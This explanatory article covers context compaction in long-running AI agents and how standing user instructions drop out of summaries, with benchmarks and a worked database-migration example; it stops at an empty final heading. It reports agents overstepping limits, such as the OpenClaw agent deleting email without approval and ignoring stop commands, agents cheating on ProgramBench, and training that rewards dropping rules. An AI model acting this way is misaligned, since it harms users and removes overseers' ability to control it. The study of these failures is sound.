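# Context compaction in long-running AI agents, and how to test the states it creates

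## Why long-running agents compress their own history

In context compaction, software replaces most of the record of an AI agent's work so far with a shorter version, usually a summary that a language model writes, and the agent continues from there. Agents that write code or do research for hours or days go through this many times, because the record of a long job outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once. A poor summary can slow the work down. Because the record includes the user's instructions, a poor summary can also leave the agent without a rule it was given, or with a false account of what it has already done.

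Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. By itself, the model only reads and writes text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call's input has to include whatever the model needs to know about the user's request, the files it has read, and any mistakes it has made.

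### How the history grows

The harness is the program that assembles this text, runs the agent's tools and determines when to compact. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first sends the model a prompt with general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request. The model may then write a closing message to the user, which ends the turn. On a long job, it more often requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the request and its output to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again with the longer prompt. This cycle is called the agent loop, and it can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn.

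Everything added to the prompt stays there. If the agent opens a 3,000-token file on its fifth step, those tokens go to the model on every later step, even if the file turned out to be irrelevant.

The workspace is everything that persists outside the context window, including files, code, notes, running programs and, in some jobs, a live database. The agent can change it through tool calls, but the model sees only the parts that tool outputs have brought into the prompt. Compaction shortens the context but doesn't change the workspace. If the agent deleted a file, the file stays deleted whatever happens to the context, but the reason for deleting it may exist only in the context unless the agent wrote it down.

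### The limit of the window

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming jobs, tested agents with context windows of 197,000 to 1 million tokens. A harness can set a lower limit than the model does. GPT-5.5, for example, had 1 million tokens through OpenAI's API but 400,000 inside Codex. Once the history reaches the limit, the harness has to cut something or stop the run. The crudest way to cut is to drop the oldest text, which on a long job includes the original request.

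Runs do get this long in SWE-Marathon, where one job is to port Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, to another programming language, and time limits range from 2 to 10 hours. Agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt over 1,300 attempts, and the largest attempt used 877 million. These totals count the same text again each time the harness re-sends it, so they are much larger than the histories. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens.

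OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, ran longer. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on September 5, 2026, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a system of cooperating agents proved that a smoothly starting flow can develop unbounded speeds. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once, and the effort took about 130 billion output tokens. Spread evenly over 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens each, thirteen times the largest window in SWE-Marathon. OpenAI does not say how the agents managed their histories. A succession of short-lived agents could have produced the same total without compaction, so the run is evidence only of how long AI systems now work on one problem.

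### Cost, and the decline in performance

Larger context windows would delay the limit, and windows have already grown almost 500-fold since GPT-3, which took 2,048 tokens. Anthropic nevertheless advises against waiting for larger ones, arguing that irrelevant material degrades performance in windows of every size. Long histories are also expensive because the model processes the whole history at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 100 steps, the history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 10 million tokens in total. After 1,000 steps, the history is 2 million tokens long and the total is about 1 billion, a hundred times as much processing for ten times as many steps. Providers reduce this expense with caching, which reuses earlier computation as long as each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Bolin notes that the cost of running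 the model then grows linearly. Compaction breaks the match, so the first call after it can reuse much less of the earlier computation.

Context rot is the fall in a model's reliability as its input gets longer. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on deliberately simple tasks, varying the length of the input while holding the difficulty fixed. The models became less reliable as the input grew, even when they only had to copy a series of repeated words.

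Those results came from single calls. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures the effect on agents more directly. It uses 15 office tasks, such as collecting final exam details from a course website and an inbox into a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same across versions, but larger versions contain more courses, announcements and emails, with size measured by the number of tokens an agent would need to read. With 8,000 tokens of material, GPT-5.2 at its medium setting completed 72.0% of 75 runs. With 256,000 tokens it completed 21.3%, although all of the material fit in its 400,000-token window. Claude Opus 4.5 fell further, from 96.0% to 14.7%, but its window held 200,000 tokens and the harness cut off the oldest text beyond that, so its figure combines the effects of longer context and lost text. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well remain reliable at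 greater lengths.

One agent read the first 100 products in a catalogue of more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another retrieved a machine's vibration reading correctly as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. A third changed the column names in a file despite an explicit instruction not to. An agent can therefore break a rule that is still in its context, before any summary has replaced it, and anyone testing whether compaction caused a broken rule has to allow for this. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a similar problem in web agents. Their success rates fell from 40 to 50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the task was part of a longer history, mostly because the agents lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops.

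But more courses and more emails also mean more work, so some of the decline in LOCA-bench may come from the extra steps rather than the longer text. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the two. Nine models carried out chains of up to 32 operations, such as updates to a set of account balances, either with the full history in view or with a shortened history and some carried-over state. Success fell as the chains got longer in both conditions, and it fell faster with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, and warns that cutting the context to save money is likely to backfire. The tasks were synthetic, the models were mostly small or old (GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku were among them), and the histories were far shorter than those in LOCA-bench, so we can't infer much about what happens at 200,000 tokens. The results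 do suggest that an agent does worse when it loses its earlier working, even on a short task.

The evidence is mixed on whether compaction repairs the decline. When Zeng and colleagues turned it on, with 128,000 tokens of material, two of the models they tried completed two more runs out of 75 and GPT-5.2 completed two fewer, differences that could easily be noise. In SWE-Marathon, a harness called Terminus 2 summarised the history in 71 scored runs. None of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of its other runs. But harder jobs run longer and so trigger more summaries, so the comparison cannot show whether the summaries caused the failures.

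Timing seems to matter. *AutoCompact* (2026) compared ways of compacting on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks. A model with its full history in a 256,000-token window solved 30.4% of them, and 28.8% when the harness forced a compaction at 16,000 tokens. After training to compact at moments of its own choosing, the model did better than it had with the full history, even where that history would have fitted. (Part of the gain may come from the training itself.)

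The context window's limit is a stronger reason for compaction than performance is. An agent with 5 million tokens of history and a window of 1 million has to drop most of that history from its context. Whether compacting before the window is full improves the agent's performance depends on how good the summary is.

### From book summaries to coding agents

The method is older than the agents that now depend on it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how GPT-3, whose context window held only a few pages, was used to summarise entire novels. The model summarised each chunk of a book, then summarised the combined summaries, and repeated this until a single summary was left. This worked on books of hundreds of thousands of words. The summaries contained important events but often left out important details, and about 5% of them matched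 the quality of human-written summaries.

A compacting agent faces a harder problem than the book procedure does. The book procedure has the shape of a tree, so even in a very long novel any given passage goes through only about four rounds of summary, and a reader who doubts a statement can trace it back to the original page. An agent's summaries form a chain in which each one goes into the next, so an instruction from the first minute has to be preserved in all of them. An agent may also rely on its summary to take consequential actions, such as migrating a database, which nobody does with a summary of a novel.

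*MemGPT* (2023) took a different approach, borrowed from operating systems. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) explains that MemGPT treats the context window like a computer's main memory and external databases like its disk, with a memory manager moving text between the two as needed. This makes the context appear unlimited. MemGPT handled long documents and extended conversations, and later became a platform called Letta.

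Coding agents made compaction routine. In an early version of Codex, users had to trigger it with a command. The harness now compacts the history automatically once it passes a threshold. OpenAI then began to train models for compaction. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model natively trained to work across several context windows this way. OpenAI said that in internal tests the model could work on one task for more than 24 hours.

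### A database migration with 35 boundaries

Suppose a coding agent is moving a company's customer database to a new system. At the start, the user adds one rule: "do not delete customer records without asking". This is a standing constraint, an instruction that applies to the whole run. The agent has a window of 200,000 tokens. Its harness compacts the context when it reaches 160,000 tokens, which leaves room for the summary and the next few steps. The rebuilt context is 20,000 tokens long. These numbers are illustrative but realistic.

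The point at which the harness removes the old history and the agent continues from the shorter version is a compaction boundary. Starting from an empty context, the first boundary comes after 160,000 tokens. The context then drops to 20,000, so it takes another 140,000 tokens to reach the threshold again, and the same goes for every later boundary. If the whole migration adds 5 million tokens, the number of boundaries after the first is

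(5,000,000 − 160,000) ÷ 140,000 ≈ 34.6

which means 34 complete rounds, and 35 boundaries in all. The last comes at 4.92 million tokens, and the agent finishes the job with 100,000 tokens in its context. At 2,000 tokens a step the run takes 2,500 steps, with a boundary every 70 steps or so. Counted the way Desai and colleagues count, with every re-sent token included, it would come to roughly 225 million tokens, which is well above their average and well below their maximum.

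At each boundary, seven of every eight tokens disappear. The user's rule is about ten tokens long. Suppose the agent finds several thousand duplicate customer records shortly after the twentieth boundary. Deleting duplicates is an ordinary part of a migration. Whether the agent stops to ask will depend heavily on whether the rule has survived twenty rewrites in wording that plainly covers duplicates. The summary might also say that the user has approved the clean-up, when the user approved it only for a test copy. Because the original exchange is gone from the context, the agent may have no way to check that statement before it deletes real records. Few tests examine an agent at this point. Desai and colleagues observe that most agent benchmarks consist of short jobs, such as a single code change or an exercise of 5 to 10 minutes. Jobs that short will usually end before the first boundary.

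## How a compaction step works

When the migration agent's context reaches 160,000 tokens, the harness has to replace it with one of about 20,000 and let the job carry on. Harnesses differ in the details, but the steps are roughly these:

```
after each turn, once every tool call has returned:
    if tokens(context) >= threshold, or someone has asked for compaction:
        older, recent = split(history)
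        summary = model(system_prompt, tools, older, summary_instructions)
        if summary is empty:
            try again, or stop the run
        history = [summary] + recent
        context = system_prompt + tools + project_files + history
```

The system prompt holds the developer's general instructions. The project files are instruction files that the harness reads from disk. The recent part of the history is the last few turns, kept word for word. Some systems keep no recent turns, and the summary replaces the whole history.

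Compaction has to wait for running tools to finish. Navid (2025) explains in *Automatic context compaction*, a tutorial for Anthropic's Claude models, that the API (the interface other software uses to call the model) can't compact a conversation that ends with an unanswered tool call. If the migration agent has just started copying a table, the harness waits for the result. A single large result can push the context well past the threshold, and the summariser still has to read it. OpenAI requires the history a developer submits for compaction to fit in the model's window, so a sensible threshold is some way below that limit.

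### What triggers it

Most systems compact automatically at a set number of tokens or a set share of the window. Claude's API has a default threshold of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000, according to AWS's *Compaction*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI lets the developer choose the threshold, and its sample code uses 200,000 tokens. The lowest value OpenAI accepts is 1,000, according to the *Claude Code* guide from LiteLLM, which routes requests between model providers. Docker Agent compacts at 90% of the window, according to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the same default in Inspect, its software for testing models. Mux, a coding tool from Coder, compacts at 70%. Users can set the threshold no higher than 90%, or turn automatic compaction off.

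Whether the trigger is a fixed number of tokens or a share of the window matters more as windows grow. Suppose the migration moves to a model with a window of 1 million tokens, and the rebuilt context stays at 20,000. Over the 5-million-token job, a trigger at 150,000 tokens gives 38 boundaries, while a trigger at 90% of the window gives 5. The higher trigger means compaction rewrites the user's rule far fewer times, but some calls carry almost 900,000 tokens, with the expense and unreliability of long contexts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the default trigger depends on the model and configuration, and users can change it with a command, for instance to 500,000 tokens.

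A harness also has to count tokens correctly. Navid warns that when caching is on, most of the history appears under a separate counter for cached tokens. A harness that checks only the ordinary input counter will then compact too late.

Users can start a compaction themselves. In Claude Code, they can name a topic for the summary to focus on, or summarise only the part of the conversation before or after a chosen message. Docker Agent accepts a manual command even when automatic compaction is off. Claude Code and Mux can also compact an idle conversation.

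Developers can have their own code decide when to compact. Claude's API has supported this since September 2026, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends it over a token threshold wherever it is available. It lets compaction happen between two pieces of work, whereas a token threshold could trigger it halfway through a table in the migration. For example, Navid suggests compacting a customer service agent's context after every third completed ticket.

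On-demand compaction can also run in the background. The agent keeps working while a separate call writes the summary, and the developer's code replaces the summarized turns with the summary when it arrives. Turns that the agent added in the meantime are kept unchanged after the summary. The summary may therefore list as pending a step that the agent has since finished, and the agent has to work out from the later turns that the step is done.

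An agent can choose the moment as well, as the trained model in *AutoCompact* did.

### What the summariser reads

The agent's own model usually writes the summary. In Navid's set-up, the compaction request contains the same system prompt, tools and messages as an ordinary call, plus an instruction to summarise. When LiteLLM does the compacting itself, an operator can assign the summary to a different model. Using a cheaper model saves money, but the stronger model then has only the cheaper one's summary of its earlier work.

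From the second boundary on, the summariser reads the last rebuilt context and the steps since then, not the original history. If the harness keeps no early messages, the user's message giving the deletion rule is already gone after the first boundary.

The short default instructions for Claude's threshold compaction tell the model that a summary will replace the raw history so that it can continue the task. They ask for anything helpful, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but don't mention rules from the user. A capable model may well include the deletion rule anyway, since it would be helpful.

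Navid gives a longer prompt for developers who write their own summariser. Its five headings are the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps, and context to preserve. Under the task, the model has to record "any clarifications or constraints they specified", where "they" means the user. The discoveries include approaches that failed and why, and the context to preserve includes promises made to the user. This prompt has an obvious place for the deletion rule, and it covers things that an agent focused on its next step could easily leave out.

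Developers can supply their own instructions, which replace the default completely on Claude's API but are added to it in Inspect. Anthropic's example is "Focus on preserving code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions." A developer who uses that sentence alone on Claude's API removes the default's request for next steps, probably without meaning to. Inspect can also warn the model, before it summarises, to save important material to a memory outside the context.

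Compaction sometimes returns no summary. AWS says this can happen with the on-demand version when the output is cut off, the history is too long, or the model refuses. A classifier also screens custom instructions, and if it flags them, the API returns an empty response without attempting a summary. The harness has to check for this, because an agent that continued from an empty summary would lose its history.

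### Two summaries from a support queue

Navid prints the summaries from a complete run, so readers can see what one compaction keeps and the next one drops. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to process five support tickets, which meant classifying each problem, searching a knowledge base, setting a priority, choosing a team, drafting a reply and marking the ticket complete. Navid set the threshold at 5,000 tokens, far lower than anyone would use for a long job, so that compaction would happen during a short demonstration, and it happened twice.

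At the first boundary, the model read 5,661 tokens and wrote a 758-token summary. The summary covered the task, the two completed tickets, some facts about the tools and what to do next. The next call had 2,087 tokens of input.

The second summary repeated the task statement word for word but kept less detail about the completed tickets. The first summary had included the tracking number that one customer reported as invalid, and the names of both the product another customer ordered and the one that arrived. The second left out all three. It also dropped the company's refund policy, which the agent had noted from the knowledge base. These omissions didn't hurt the run, because the tickets were finished and the agent could look up the policy again.

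Both summaries also included a rule that the agent could make certain tool calls in parallel. The agent had worked this out itself, and the user never gave it as an instruction. The rule was sensible, but it appeared alongside facts about the tools, with nothing to show where it came from.

The second summary was 1,027 tokens long, about a third longer than the first, because it had more tickets to describe. With 500 tickets rather than five, the model would have to shorten the descriptions much further or let the summary take up more and more of the context window.

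Compaction reduced total tokens by 34%, from 113,507 to 75,083, although the agent took two more turns and wrote more text. Navid says quality held up, and the agent finished all five tickets in both runs. But there was only one run with compaction and one without, and they used different tickets, so they can't show whether compaction made the replies better or worse.

### What stays word for word

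In Claude Code, what happens to an instruction depends on how it got into the context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* sets out the cases:

| Where the instruction is | What happens at a boundary |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Stays unchanged, because it isn't part of the history |
| CLAUDE.md, the instruction file in the project's main folder | Claude Code reads it again from disk |
| Rules for particular files or folders | Disappear until the agent next opens a matching file |
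| Skills (reusable instruction files) the agent has used | Return, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total |
| The user's messages | Go into the summary |

The migration agent's user typed the deletion rule as a message, so the rule survives compaction only if the summary includes it. If the user had put the rule in CLAUDE.md, it would have returned word for word after each of the 35 compaction boundaries.

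Compaction can remove rules that apply to particular folders. Suppose a project's billing folder has a rule against changing invoice numbers. After a compaction boundary, the rule returns to the context when the agent reads or edits a file in that folder. But if the agent changes invoices by sending a command straight to the database, it opens no matching file, and the rule presumably stays out of the context. Long skills can also lose instructions, because Claude Code cuts text from the end. Anthropic advises putting the most important instructions near the top.

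Right after compaction, Claude Code also re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its path. Re-reading helps an agent that was editing a few small files, but an agent that was studying a long database schema has to open it again.

With on-demand compaction on Claude's API, a developer can keep the last few turns and have the summary cover only the older ones. Keeping recent turns takes more work when a threshold triggers compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a setting, off by default, that pauses the API after the summary is written so that the developer's code can put back recent messages or particular instructions before the agent continues. OpenAI's compaction endpoint, which a developer calls separately, may return some items from the old window alongside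 the compacted item, and OpenAI tells developers to pass on the result without removing anything.

Compaction can also drop tools. If a developer adds a tool to an OpenAI agent partway through a conversation, automatic compaction preserves the tool's description, but compaction that the developer triggers explicitly does not. The developer then has to supply the tool again. The tools an agent has after compaction could therefore depend on how the compaction was triggered.

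### The migration agent after its twentieth boundary

By the twentieth boundary, the migration has added 2.82 million tokens. Suppose that the harness rebuilds the 20,000-token context from 6,000 tokens of system prompt and tool descriptions, 1,000 of project instructions, a summary of 3,000, and the last five steps, which take up 10,000. Shortened, the summary might read:

> Task: Move the customer database to the new system. Ask the user before deleting customer records.
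>
> Done: Copied and checked 41 of 60 tables. Rewrote the import script after date fields failed in the orders table.
>
> Decisions: Keep the old customer IDs. The user approved removing duplicates from the test copy.
>
> Current work: Copying the contacts table. The new table has 212 fewer rows than the old one.
>
> Next: Find the cause of the difference, then copy the remaining 18 tables.

This is a good summary, and an agent could continue from it. Much of what it leaves out is still in the workspace. The agent can open the import script to see how it fixed the date fields, and it can count the rows again.

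However, the workspace has no record of whether "duplicates" in the user's approval meant identical rows or merely customers with the same name. The agent can find out only by asking the user again, and the summary gives it no particular reason to do so.

### Cleared, readable and encrypted histories

A harness can free up space without writing a summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes removing old tool results by rule before the prompt reaches the model. A similar rule removes old thinking blocks, which are records of the model's reasoning. When only tool results are removed, the messages from the user and the agent stay as they were, so the deletion rule would survive exactly. The agent could reopen most of the files whose contents were removed, but it could not recover a result that described a temporary state, such as the number of rows in a table before the agent changed it.

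But clearing tool results only delays the problem. Suppose they make up 80% of the 2,000 tokens that each step of the migration adds. Clearing them all would leave 400 tokens a step, so the agent would reach its threshold after about 400 steps rather than 80. The whole job takes 2,500 steps, so the remaining messages would total a million tokens, and the window holds only 200,000.

When a model writes a summary, people may not be able to read it, though Claude's API returns it as ordinary text. In the on-demand version, the text comes with a signature, a code that the API uses to check that nobody has changed it. The developer has to send the summary back exactly as it arrived, and AWS says the API rejects an altered one. So a developer who notices that the deletion rule is missing can't add it there, but can repeat it in a message after the summary. Only developers who run their own summariser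 can edit the text freely.

People may not read a summary even when they can. Claude Code, for example, tells the user that it has compacted the conversation but doesn't show the summary in the terminal as it is written.

OpenAI's API returns an encrypted item instead. OpenAI says the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and isn't meant for people to interpret. The developer stores it and sends it back with the next request, but can't tell whether it contains an ordinary summary or whether it includes the deletion rule. Asking the agent what rules it is following gives only indirect evidence, since an agent may state a rule when asked and still overlook it while working. Encryption also limits which compacted states a tester can build by hand.

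This may be a reasonable trade if the encrypted item preserves more of the model's reasoning than a readable summary would, but OpenAI's guide includes no measurements of that. For an agent with permission to delete customer records, a readable summary seems worth some loss of performance, provided someone checks it.

### Training models to continue from their own summaries

A model can write a summary when instructed to, without special training. But developers have begun to train models on the whole cycle of working, summarising and continuing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

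One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. To include compaction, the developer needs training runs that cross boundaries. A low threshold achieves this cheaply. If the harness compacts at 16,000 tokens and rebuilds a context of 4,000, a job of 110,000 tokens crosses eight boundaries. (Summarising 16,000 tokens is easier than summarising 160,000, so the skill may not carry over completely.)

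The developer scores the finished job and applies the result to everything the model wrote along the way. In the simplest version, each run changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log p(token)

where R is the run's reward, b is the average reward of similar runs, and the sum covers every token the model wrote, including its summaries. The last part is the direction of change that would make those tokens more likely. If the run did better than average, the model becomes more likely to write such summaries again. If it did worse, the model becomes less likely to. Nobody has to say what a good summary contains, because the model learns to keep whatever tends to lead to success later.

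R measures only what the developer chose to score. Suppose the reward for a database migration is 1 if the new database passes its tests and 0 otherwise. In a job where the agent never has a reason to delete anything, losing the deletion rule doesn't change the reward, so training doesn't favor summaries that keep it. If the developer also rewards shorter summaries, training slightly favors dropping the rule.

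Jobs in which the rule does matter can be worse. Stopping to ask takes time, and in training there may be nobody to answer. Suppose that 60% of runs succeed when the summaries keep the rule, and 65% when they lose it, because the agent removes the duplicates and moves on. Training will then favour summaries without the rule. The developer can correct this by subtracting a penalty whenever the agent deletes records without asking. If agents that have lost the rule do this in 30% of runs, and agents that have kept it never do, the penalty has to satisfy

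0.30 × penalty > 0.65 − 0.60

so it has to be larger than about 0.17, where a successful migration earns 1. These numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. The developer has to know which rules matter, create situations in which breaking them is tempting, and detect when the agent does so.

A model rewarded only for task success in this training may still keep the rule, because its other training taught it to follow instructions. But a higher score afterward isn't evidence that it does. *AutoCompact* reports a gain on SWE-bench Verified, which counts a repair as solved if the code passes a set of tests. An agent that forgot an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" would get the same score, as long as the code worked.

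## How standing instructions drop out of summaries

Users tend to discover that a rule has been lost only when the agent does something they had forbidden. In the best-known suspected case, in February 2026, an agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to wait for her approval.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles chores such as email and calendars, on a Mac mini. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her accounts. She then asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She gave this instruction only in the chat.

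The agent began deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. One of the agent's commands carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and told the agent to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

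Yue blamed compaction. The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during that step. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, a Fortune column (Ahmed, 2026), reports that she called it a "rookie mistake" and that her post drew close to 10 million views.

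Her explanation is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. None of these accounts includes the summary, so outsiders can't check whether the instruction was missing from it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes the explanation to Yue. Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central reports that she said she might have missed something, and that this was "the part I haven't figured out yet". A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. Either those messages didn't reach the model in time or the model continued despite them.

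Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to re-create the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same instruction. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. The researchers took 20 runs to the compaction point and continued each one five times, with neutral messages such as "Keep going."

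The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions that started from a summary without the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 that started from a summary with it. These rates are rough because the 100 sessions came from 20 summaries. Yue's agent may also have run on a different model. Still, the experiment shows that compaction with this prompt can cause the failure she described.

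### How often a rule survives one boundary

Wang and colleagues then built ConPACT, a larger test of what they call side constraints, which are user instructions that govern how a task should proceed without changing its goal. They wrote 15 of these constraints, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form", and inserted them into the first user message of existing histories. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. A separate model judged whether each summary still stated the constraint, and a human who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with all of them.

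The table gives the share of rules that survived. The general prompt is Anthropic's default. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, adds a section for constraints.

| Summarising model and prompt | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
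| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Wang and colleagues report that the methods they tested kept an average of 17% of standing instructions. The average would be about 23% without two methods that don't use a language model to summarise and that kept almost nothing. Neither average is very informative, because results for one model with one prompt range from 6.7% to 98%. The chat histories are also an odd test because each one joins about 128 separate conversations. A summary could reasonably leave out an instruction from the first conversation as no longer applicable.

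The methods kept a larger share of the rules that real users had written, but still lost most of them. Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from GitHub issues, along with the histories of the coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) got a much higher figure from real sessions between programmers and Claude Code in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They identified 269 constraints in 44 sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. (A second, somewhat stricter judging model put it at about 75%.) The two studies used different models, prompts and definitions, so the gap has no single explanation. One likely reason is that many constraints in the real sessions described the product, and summaries rarely lose those. The summaries lost 6% of feature requirements, but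 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could touch.

The migration agent's deletion rule is closer to the last two kinds, so about one in three is a better guess than one in five for its loss rate at a single boundary, at least for coding agents like those in the sample.

Salle and colleagues also studied newer models on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message bans copying the original, using the internet and basing the new program on the old one. Compaction happened at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and the summary replaced the whole history. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average. Across all summaries in a run, including later ones written from earlier ones, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.51.

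### Why the rule goes and the task stays

Summary prompts concentrate on progress and next steps, which may contribute to the loss of standing instructions, but better wording only partly fixes the problem. In the ProgramBench runs, the models left out constraints that should persist even though the prompt included an explicit request for them. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly by adding an instruction to the general prompt to preserve every lasting constraint from the user. In the chat histories, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, a large improvement that still left most of the rules out of the summaries.

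Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the rules only to continue *correctly*. They did not test this hypothesis, but it fits the migration well. The agent can't take the next step without knowing which tables it has copied, but it can take hundreds of steps before the missing deletion rule matters. A summary without the rule would therefore look complete to anyone checking whether the work could continue.

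A related hypothesis is that a prohibition leaves no trace in the agent's work while the agent obeys it. After 70 steps, the migration history is full of scripts, row counts and error messages. A requirement such as "keep the old customer IDs" shows up in the code and in every check of the code, but the deletion rule shows up only once, in the user's message, because nothing has been deleted. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Missing Boundary* that people naturally describe progress in positive terms, so a summary can be coherent without any of the prohibitions.

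One result from Wang and colleagues gives this some support. They kept only the last five turns of each history. This preserved 17.5% of the constraints from GitHub issues, even though the issue came at the start of the history, and they noticed that some agents had repeated the constraint while working. When they inserted constraints into finished histories, where no agent could have repeated them, the same method kept at most 0.4%.

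The amount of other material in the history also affects whether a rule is kept. In the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew, while the summaries hardly got longer. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one. Earlier rules were also lost more often. At 100,000 tokens, the same model and prompt kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the most recent one. The user gave the deletion rule at the start, where retention was lowest.

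Whether a standing instruction survives compaction depends on whether the user's message containing it stays in the context. Keeping only the last five turns rewrites nothing, yet it loses nearly every early rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests instead that rewriting a history causes constraint loss and shortening it does not. Part of its evidence is that agents solved as many coding tasks when old tool outputs were replaced with placeholders as they did with summarising. But that result measures how many tasks the agents solved, not whether they followed the constraints, and Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original task prompt.

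### What agents do without the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on short office scenarios. The agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did some routine work, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule in 189 episodes. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. When they had never received the rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes.

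In a subset of 81 compacted episodes, Chen had three models vote on whether each summary still contained the rule. The agent broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary lost it. The histories were only a few thousand tokens long, and Chen set a tight word limit on the summaries, so we can infer little from the 30% figure about a 160,000-token context. The difference between kept and lost rules is more likely to hold there.

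Chen also had some models work from summaries that other models had written. Across five company rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 1 of 15 episodes when it used its own summaries, and in 8 of 15 when it used DeepSeek's. An agent can therefore look careful only because its summariser is good. If a developer switches to a cheaper summariser, the agent might break rules more often, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

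Ying and colleagues controlled what the summaries contained. They placed five models in simulated operations jobs. In one, the agent could prepare to roll back a production system but needed the release owner's approval to do it. None of 100 runs led to an unauthorised action when the agent had the full history, and the same was true when it had a summary that included the constraints. When the summary left the constraints out, 87% of runs led to an unauthorised action. The researchers had picked the four jobs in this comparison because violations were common in them, and the rate across all ten jobs in that part of the study was 62%. This is good evidence that a missing rule changes behaviour, but it doesn't show how often real summaries lose rules, because the researchers removed them on purpose.

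The real coding sessions show a much weaker effect. Salle and colleagues found that agents violated 7 of the 24 lost constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summaries had kept (19%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Another 24 lost constraints never came up again. On ProgramBench, 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't have caused the cheating in those 10.

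These findings are compatible. Chen always gave the agent a request that broke the rule, and Ying and colleagues always gave it a way to break the rule. In ordinary work, an agent may go a long time without either.

### Four outcomes for the deletion rule

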